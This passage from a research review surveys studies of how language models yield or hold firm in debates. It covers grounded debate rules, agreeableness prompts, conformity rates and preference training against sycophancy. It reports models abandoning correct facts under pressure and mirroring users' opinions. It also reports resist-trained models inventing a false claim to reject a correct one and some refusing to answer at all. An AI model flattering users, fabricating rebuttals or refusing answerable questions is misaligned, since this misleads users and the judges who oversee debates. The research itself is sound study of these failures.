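A rule can also let a debater change its mind only for a good reason. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) designed such a rule for groups of three models that answer medical questions. The models have no assigned sides. They first answer alone, then read one another's answers and respond.

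Under the Grounded Debate Protocol, each model makes a specific claim and supports it with a ground, meaning a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline. In the second round, it must also agree with, disagree with or extend another model's claim, and any disagreement needs its own ground. A model may change its answer only if another model has given a more compelling ground or if it finds a factual error in its own reasoning.

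Under this rule, repeated disagreement alone, like that in the experiment by Hong and colleagues, would not justify a change. In an assigned debate, a similar rule could let a defender concede a point only after the critic had stated a better ground. But the defending model itself decides which ground is better, so a model inclined to agree could still find every ground compelling.

Wang and Yang tested the protocol for a different purpose, to find out whether models that agree on an answer also agree on the reasons for it. In their example, three models recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but give incompatible accounts of how the drug works. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the protocol scored 0.952 for matching reasons on one set of questions and 0.953 on a second, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary debate scored 0.892 and 0.881. However, part of the score measures similarity of wording, which may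 favour the protocol because a model that has to respond to another's claim will tend to repeat it.

Models under the protocol may have held on to reasons that they would otherwise have dropped. Among models that agreed on an answer, 9.8% of the matched steps in their reasoning contradicted each other under the protocol, compared with 3.5% after ordinary debate. However, the figure for ordinary debate leaves out the 15.2% of questions on which no two models agreed. Counting all of those as full contradictions would raise that figure to 18.2%.

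Both comparisons test the whole protocol, so they can't isolate the effect of restricting answer changes. Having to name a ground may affect how a model argues even when it is free to change its answer for any reason.

### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Dietrich's revised charitable prompt helped a defender keep its role by changing what the defender looked for. Researchers can also adjust a debater's general willingness to agree. SocraSynth (2024) was an early attempt to set the contentiousness of a debate by prompt. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) compared such settings systematically, using prompts for eight levels of agreeableness. These range from a "troublemaker" at level 1, which reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker" at level 8, which seeks agreement even if accuracy suffers.

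Groups of debaters with different combinations of agreeableness levels, built on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answered general knowledge and everyday reasoning questions. Without a judge, groups did worst when all the debaters were highly agreeable and best when they combined peacemakers with troublemakers. When a judge decided the answer, the judge's agreeableness made little difference.

This tests the instruction, since the same kind of debate ran at several settings. But the debaters had no assigned positions, and success meant reaching the correct answer. A peacemaker that starts with a wrong answer helps such a group because it readily adopts the right one. In an assigned debate, a peacemaker in the defender's role would give up its case. Pairing it with a troublemaker as critic would give the critic an advantage unrelated to the arguments. To compare the roles fairly, designers would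 need to give both sides the same setting, or run every pairing twice with the settings swapped.

One of the measures used by Yao and colleagues also treats persistence as failure. They take the questions on which the debaters initially disagree and at least one is right. The disagreement collapse rate is

DCR = (questions that do not end with everyone right) / (all such questions).

Two copies of Qwen3-32B had a rate of 62.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. If one debater keeps the right answer on all ten questions and its opponent keeps the wrong one, the rate is 100%, even though the first debater never gave way. The rate is low only if the debater with the wrong answer concedes. The second measure fits assigned positions better because it counts how often a right answer disappears from one round to the next.

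A judge can choose the right answer even if neither debater concedes. Two copies of Qwen3-32B scored 66.6% on MMLU-Pro when they debated without a judge, about the same as one copy alone, and 71.1% when another copy judged the debate. Among debates where the two disagreed at first and one was right, the share that ended without the right answer fell from 62.7% to 45.8% with a judge. The debates with and without a judge were also organised differently, so the judge may not account for the whole improvement.

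## Training models to resist bad arguments and accept good ones

Unlike rules and prompts, training changes the model itself, and can make it steadier under criticism whatever the prompt contains. To tell whether training helped, researchers need to know how often the model would have changed its answer without any criticism, and whether its changes were improvements.

### Changes that need no opponent

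*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Each copy first answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro on its own. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each answered again under three conditions, starting from its own first answer each time: reconsidering alone, seeing the other copies' answers, or seeing their answers and reasoning. The researchers repeated the test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

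| What the model saw before answering again | Answers changed, MMLU-Pro | Answers changed, GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 37.0% | 39.2% |
| The other copies' answers | 46.9% | 46.5% |
| Their answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 51.1% |

More than a third of the answers changed with no new information. Researchers have to subtract those changes to measure the other copies' influence.

The same correction applies to debates. If 30 of 100 models change their answer against an opponent, and 11 of 100 do so when they reconsider alone, the opponent accounts for a net increase of 19 percentage points. This is a net figure because an opponent can also keep a model from changing its answer. For example, 24 models might have changed only because of the opponent, while 5 that would have changed alone kept their answer.

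In the MMLU-Pro data, after seeing the other copies' answers, GPT-4o changed 1,094 answers that it had kept when alone and kept 581 that it had changed when alone. The difference is 513 of 5,200 cases, or 9.9 percentage points. Hao and colleagues prefer a stricter measure, which counts only switches to an answer that another copy had given. GPT-4o made such a switch on 960 (29.3%) of the 3,277 answers it had kept when alone. Some of those switches may still be chance. When the researchers sent GPT-4o the same question three times, 22.4% of the pairs of responses disagreed.

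How often a model changes its answers without an opponent also depends on the model and the instructions. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when neutrally asked to answer again and 16.7% when explicitly asked to reconsider. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that even a challenge that contains no information can help a model correct its own mistakes if it has room in its reply to reason before it answers.

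Of the 960 switches under the strict measure, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another, so a count of switches doesn't show whether answers improved. Individual copies were slightly more accurate after seeing the others' reasoning than after reconsidering alone, but the majority vote was right on 77.35% of questions either way.

Hao and colleagues also tried to prevent harmful switches by prompting the copies most likely to switch to think independently. Switches from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points, but the copies also became harder to correct, with switches from wrong to right falling by 2.1 points. Accuracy did not detectably improve.

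In a further experiment, Hao and colleagues presented the same wrong answers with different kinds of support. GPT-4o adopted 64.4% of them when it saw only the answer, 78.2% when the answer came with generic text that resembled reasoning but solved nothing, and 87.0% when it came with a plausible wrong argument. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 20.0%, 11.8% and 37.2%. They had picked questions on which GPT-4o was easily misled, so the gap between the two models means little. But adding generic text made DeepSeek less likely to adopt a wrong answer, whereas it made GPT-4o more likely to do so. Both models were misled most often by specific wrong arguments, which a capable critic with a weak case would write.

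### Facts and opinions under sustained argument

Many of those questions were hard, so a model had reason to doubt its first answer. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested positions that models should hold much more firmly: that the Earth is round, that 2 + 2 = 4, that evolution is true, that people have landed on the Moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They argued against each position with eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, without offering any evidence against the facts. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement.

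All 16 models gave way at least once. The older ones usually did so within three to eight turns. Some of the newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, withstood arguments that had worked on every older model, and gave way only after longer exchanges.

The improvement may be larger than this suggests. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and recorded whether a model gave way in any of the five, so their results show that models can give way on these positions, but not how often. Suppose an older model gives way in 60% of runs and a newer one in 10%. If the runs are independent, the older model gives way at least once in five runs 99% of the time, and the newer one 41% of the time. Over five facts, both would very likely give way on at least one.

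Opinions seem easier to move. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, including gun rights and free will. A simulated user argued for one side of a topic over five turns, and for the other side in a separate conversation. An assistant counted as mirroring the user if its verdict matched the user's side in both conversations. The median rate of mirroring was 50% when the user asked for the assistant's opinion and 79% when the user argued without asking.

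The two rates are not quite comparable. Assistants rarely state an opinion unless someone asks, so in the second kind of conversation the judge model classified whether they conceded, resisted or stayed balanced. An assistant that granted good points to both sides might count as mirroring. The assistants also had no instructions to defend anything, so these results show the default behavior that a defender's role prompt has to change.

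### How preference optimisation works

Researchers have tried to change such habits mainly through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, illustrate such a pair with a trivia question about the only singer to have recorded three James Bond themes. A model has correctly answered Shirley Bassey, and its partner suggests Paul McCartney. In the preferred reply, the model disagrees and repeats Bassey, while in the rejected reply it agrees that it was McCartney.

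The most common version, direct preference optimisation or DPO, adjusts the model to reduce the loss

L = −log σ(β [log(π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)) − log(π(l|x) / π₀(l|x))]).

Here x is the conversation so far, w is the preferred reply and l is the rejected one. The model in training gives a reply probability π, and a frozen copy made before training gives it probability π₀. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model must stay to the frozen copy.

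Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the Bassey reply and halves that of the McCartney reply. The bracket becomes log 4, or about 1.39, and with β = 0.5, the loss falls to 0.41. Training repeats such adjustments over thousands of pairs.

The loss doesn't include the reason one reply is better than the other. If the preferred reply disagrees with the partner in every pair, the model can reduce its loss by disagreeing with everyone. What the model learns depends on which replies the researchers pair and how they label them.

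### Training debaters to win

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used preference optimisation to train models to argue for assigned positions. The debate format was similar to that of Khan and colleagues. Two copies of a small model, Llama-3-8B, each made two speeches about a short story.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. They then had it debate itself. Whenever the side in training was due to speak, the model wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. After two rounds, this gave four possible endings. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained to give well-calibrated probabilities, gave its confidence in that side at each ending. A speech's reward was the average confidence over the endings it led to.

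For example, suppose one opening leads to final confidences of 0.7 and 0.5, and the alternative leads to 0.4 both times. Their rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. Ordinary DPO would record only that the first speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues kept the size of the difference by setting a target probability for preferring speech a to speech b,

P(a preferred to b) = σ(γ(r_a − r_b)),

where r is the reward and γ is a constant that they set to 7. In this example the target is σ(1.4), or about 80%. A pair with nearly equal rewards would have a target close to 50% and would teach the model little.

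The two speeches in a pair always defend the same answer, so the model learns to argue better for whichever side it is assigned and never learns to switch. Conceding would usually lower the judge's confidence, so this training should also make concessions rarer. However, Arnesen and colleagues report only wins and judge accuracy and do not report concessions.

The debater's expected win rate against other versions saved during training rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy was just 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained debaters than with ones that had only imitated transcripts. Consultants trained in the same way became more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the trained consultants mostly repeated themselves, with 98% of the quoted material in their second speech coming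 from their first.

These results don't show that the debaters learned to withstand objections. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two sets of speeches whose writers had never seen each other's arguments. Debates with a single round, which allowed no replies, were as informative as debates with two. The training seems to have taught the model to present evidence for its side, which is useful to a judge but is only part of defending a position against objections.

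### The cost of training only for resistance

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models to defend or revise their own answers. Two small models discussed trivia questions, and at each turn they wrote several alternative replies, some accepting and some resistant. This produced a tree of possible conversations. The score of a reply y was

s(y) = correct(y) + Σ s(y′),

where correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the replies y′ that directly follow it. A reply that only says "I disagree" can therefore score well if it leads to right answers later. Pairs of alternative replies with different scores became the training data.

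Some pairs, like the one about Shirley Bassey, rewarded resistance. Others rewarded acceptance by preferring a reply that agreed with the partner, for example when the model had said McCartney and its partner said Bassey. Persuasion-Balanced Training used equal numbers of both kinds. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-70B on new trivia conversations, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Right when the partner argued for a wrong answer | Right when the partner argued for the right answer | Overall |
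|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Resistance only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Acceptance only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Models trained only for resistance almost stopped accepting corrections. On average, this training didn't make the 70B model more resistant either, probably because some runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all. The trade-off was clearer for Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy against wrong arguments rose from 27.1% to 54.7% while its accuracy after corrections fell from 59.2% to 19.4%.

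Models trained only to resist could also invent reasons to reject correct claims. In one conversation, the partner correctly said that Martin Peters had scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final. The model replied that the goal was an own goal by a German player. An assigned advocate with the same habit would keep its position but mislead the judge.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined how the balanced 8B model decided when to switch. A simple statistical model predicted 96% of its decisions from the probabilities the 8B model gave to its own answer and to its partner's. How confident the partner sounded made no significant difference. So the 8B model had learned to pick whichever answer it found more plausible. That worked well on trivia because plausible answers were usually right, but it's weaker than judging an argument on its merits, since a sound argument for a surprising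 answer might still fail to persuade it.

### Mixing resistance and correction

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, applied the same idea to longer exchanges. Their test begins with a multiple-choice question about general knowledge or safety. The model then receives three messages in a row, which argue for a wrong answer if it answered correctly and for the right answer if it didn't. After each message, the researchers ask the question again, but they leave the repeated question and the model's reply out of the conversation.

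Before training, repeating a wrong answer swayed the smaller models about as much as logical arguments did. Repetition made seven open-weight models abandon 76.0% of their correct answers, and logical arguments made them abandon 73.4%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abandoned more correct answers in response to logical arguments (40.3%) than to repetition (32.2%).

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs that rewarded rebutting misleading messages, and called this resist-only training. For Holistic DPO, they added pairs that rewarded accepting corrections. They also tried prompting the untrained model to be cautious and critical.

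| Method | Safety: accuracy after misleading messages | Safety: wrong answers corrected | Knowledge: accuracy after misleading messages | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.21% | 71.65% | 1.25% | 98.74% |
| Cautious prompt | 13.65% | 87.34% | 1.96% | 98.60% |
| Resist-only training | 89.44% | 1.22% | 34.07% | 14.35% |
| Holistic DPO | 76.54% | 70.33% | 9.93% | 89.44% |

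On safety questions, Holistic DPO gave most of the benefit of resist-only training with almost none of the drawbacks. Part of the gain came from the model's higher accuracy before any persuasion, which rose from 72.0% to 89.0%. Under persuasion, it abandoned 14.0% of its correct answers, down from 94.2%. If its starting accuracy had stayed at 72.0%, abandoning 14.0% of its correct answers would have left it with an accuracy of about 62% after persuasion.

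The same method helped far less on knowledge questions, where the model still abandoned 73.5% of its correct answers. The misleading and corrective messages had the same form, so the model could tell them apart only by judging the answers themselves. In a safety question, the content of the options may show which one is safe. Rejecting a wrong answer in chemistry or law requires knowing the subject, and this model answered only 37.5% of the knowledge questions correctly without any pressure. If this explanation is correct, using a more knowledgeable model would help more than further training on pairs.

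In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how far mixed training generalises, using four small open-weight models and four sets of questions. They challenged correct answers by naming a wrong one and asking whether the model was sure, and followed incorrect answers with a note containing relevant evidence. As expected, training models only to resist pressure often made them less likely to accept evidence too. On a fact-checking set, this training cut the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave in to pressure by 32.9 percentage points and the rate at which it accepted evidence by about 50 points.

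Mixed training did better but still failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Qwen3-8B, the steadiest model before training, was the hardest to improve. Training it to resist pressure made it give in more often on all four question sets. A method that helps a very pliable model may therefore do little for one that is already steady.

Ma and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models and found that the components most responsible for giving in to pressure overlapped substantially with those responsible for accepting evidence. Changes to a model's internal activity that encouraged one behavior tended to encourage the other. When they separated the directions of change for the two behaviors before adjusting the model, they got only modest improvements, and not in every model.

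Whether models accept evidence also depends on who presents it. When the same note appeared as the user's opinion instead of as a reference, the share of mistakes the models corrected fell by 7 to 15 percentage points on average. In a debate, nearly all the evidence against a position comes from an opponent who has a reason to present it, so a model may discount good evidence there too.

### Telling the model what to respond to

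Two other studies from 2026 aimed to give training a clearer signal. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for ignoring pressure and for following evidence. For each question, they wrote one background text supporting an opinion and another supporting its opposite, and recorded the model's reply to each without pressure. Then they added a message in which an authority figure asserted the opinion. The model earned more reward the closer it stayed to its unpressured reply to the same text, so when the text contradicted the authority, the model had to follow the text to score well.

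The method improved all five models tested. On opinion questions, for example, Mistral-7B became less sensitive to pressure and more sensitive to evidence. The drift that stronger pressure caused in its replies fell from 0.081 to 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the difference between its replies to opposing texts rose from 0.187 to 0.274. However, the models received pressure and evidence separately, whereas a critic in a debate delivers both in one speech and the defender has to tell them apart.

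Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, argue that much training against sycophancy omits the information a model would need to tell reliable testimony from unreliable testimony. The usual training pairs only distinguish bare insistence from testimony with reasons. Giving more weight to pairs that rewarded accepting testimony made Qwen2.5-7B more deferential to reliable and worthless sources alike. It went from following none of the reliable sources to following 97% of them, and from rejecting 85% of the worthless sources to rejecting none.

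Their solution was to state the source's reliability in the training data. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The model is confident in its own answer with probability p, and a source that is right with probability r gives the other one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model's answer is right become

[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − r) / r],

which is less than 1 exactly when r is greater than p. A model should therefore switch only if the source is more reliable than its own confidence. If r = 0.75, a model with p = 0.7 should switch, since its odds fall to about 0.78. A model with p = 0.8 should keep its answer, since its odds are still 1.33.

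After preference optimisation on such examples, Qwen2.5-7B made the right decision 84% of the time, up from 64%. Stating the rule in a prompt raised its accuracy only to 72%. When the model was trained to imitate the correct replies, without rejected ones for comparison, its accuracy was 50%. Preference optimisation also raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 60% to 87%.

This is good evidence that one model can learn both to hold a position and to give it up, at least when it is given a number that indicates which to do. Relying on that number is also a weakness. When an independent audit contradicted a source's description of its own reliability, the trained model followed the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% before training. A debate opponent could exploit this by claiming to be very reliable.

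### Advocates and advisers

An assigned advocate should keep arguing for its claim, while a model that is giving its own answer should yield to a good reason.

| Instruction | Response to a bad objection | Response to a good objection |
|---|---|---|
| Defend the assigned claim | Rebut it | Grant the point if necessary and make the best remaining case |
| Give your own answer | Rebut it | Change the answer |

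The two kinds of training conflict only when the objection is good. In the James Bond example, suppose the designers assign a model to defend McCartney and the critic names Bassey. Persuasion-Balanced Training would favour a reply that accepts Bassey, while Arnesen and colleagues' training would favour the speech that leaves the judge most confident in McCartney. A model with only the balanced training could be worse at defending claims, especially ones it finds implausible, because it uses plausibility to decide when to switch. With only debate training, a model might keep arguing when a user needs it to admit a mistake.

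Preference optimisation can accommodate both, because the prompt x in the loss includes the role instruction. The same objection can therefore have one preferred reply for an advocate and another for an adviser. Yang and Yeung's work suggests that the training data must then cover both roles, just as theirs had to cover different levels of source reliability. They also found that the same question didn't have to appear with both a reliable and an unreliable source, so designers might be able to combine separate sets of debates and ordinary questions. Ma and colleagues found shared components, which are a reason to expect some interference between the roles. Training on proposer-critic games raises the same concern, since the critics learned to condemn correct solutions.

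Separate training could avoid the interference. Arnesen and colleagues, like Yang and Yeung, trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model without changing its original ones. Designers could load one adapter for debates and another for ordinary questions. This would suit an oversight experiment, where the researchers know each copy's role. A general assistant has to infer its role from the conversation, and an opponent might try to change that role by announcing that the debate is over and asking for an honest answer. Training would need examples in which the opponent makes such an announcement and the advocate keeps arguing.

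Even without special training, newer models may already distinguish to some extent between defending an assigned answer and giving their own. GPT-5 never conceded when instructed to argue to a person that a particular answer was right, but that doesn't show whether it would correct its own mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same good and bad objections twice, once after instructing it to defend a claim and once after asking for its own answer, and comparing both with runs that contain no objection.
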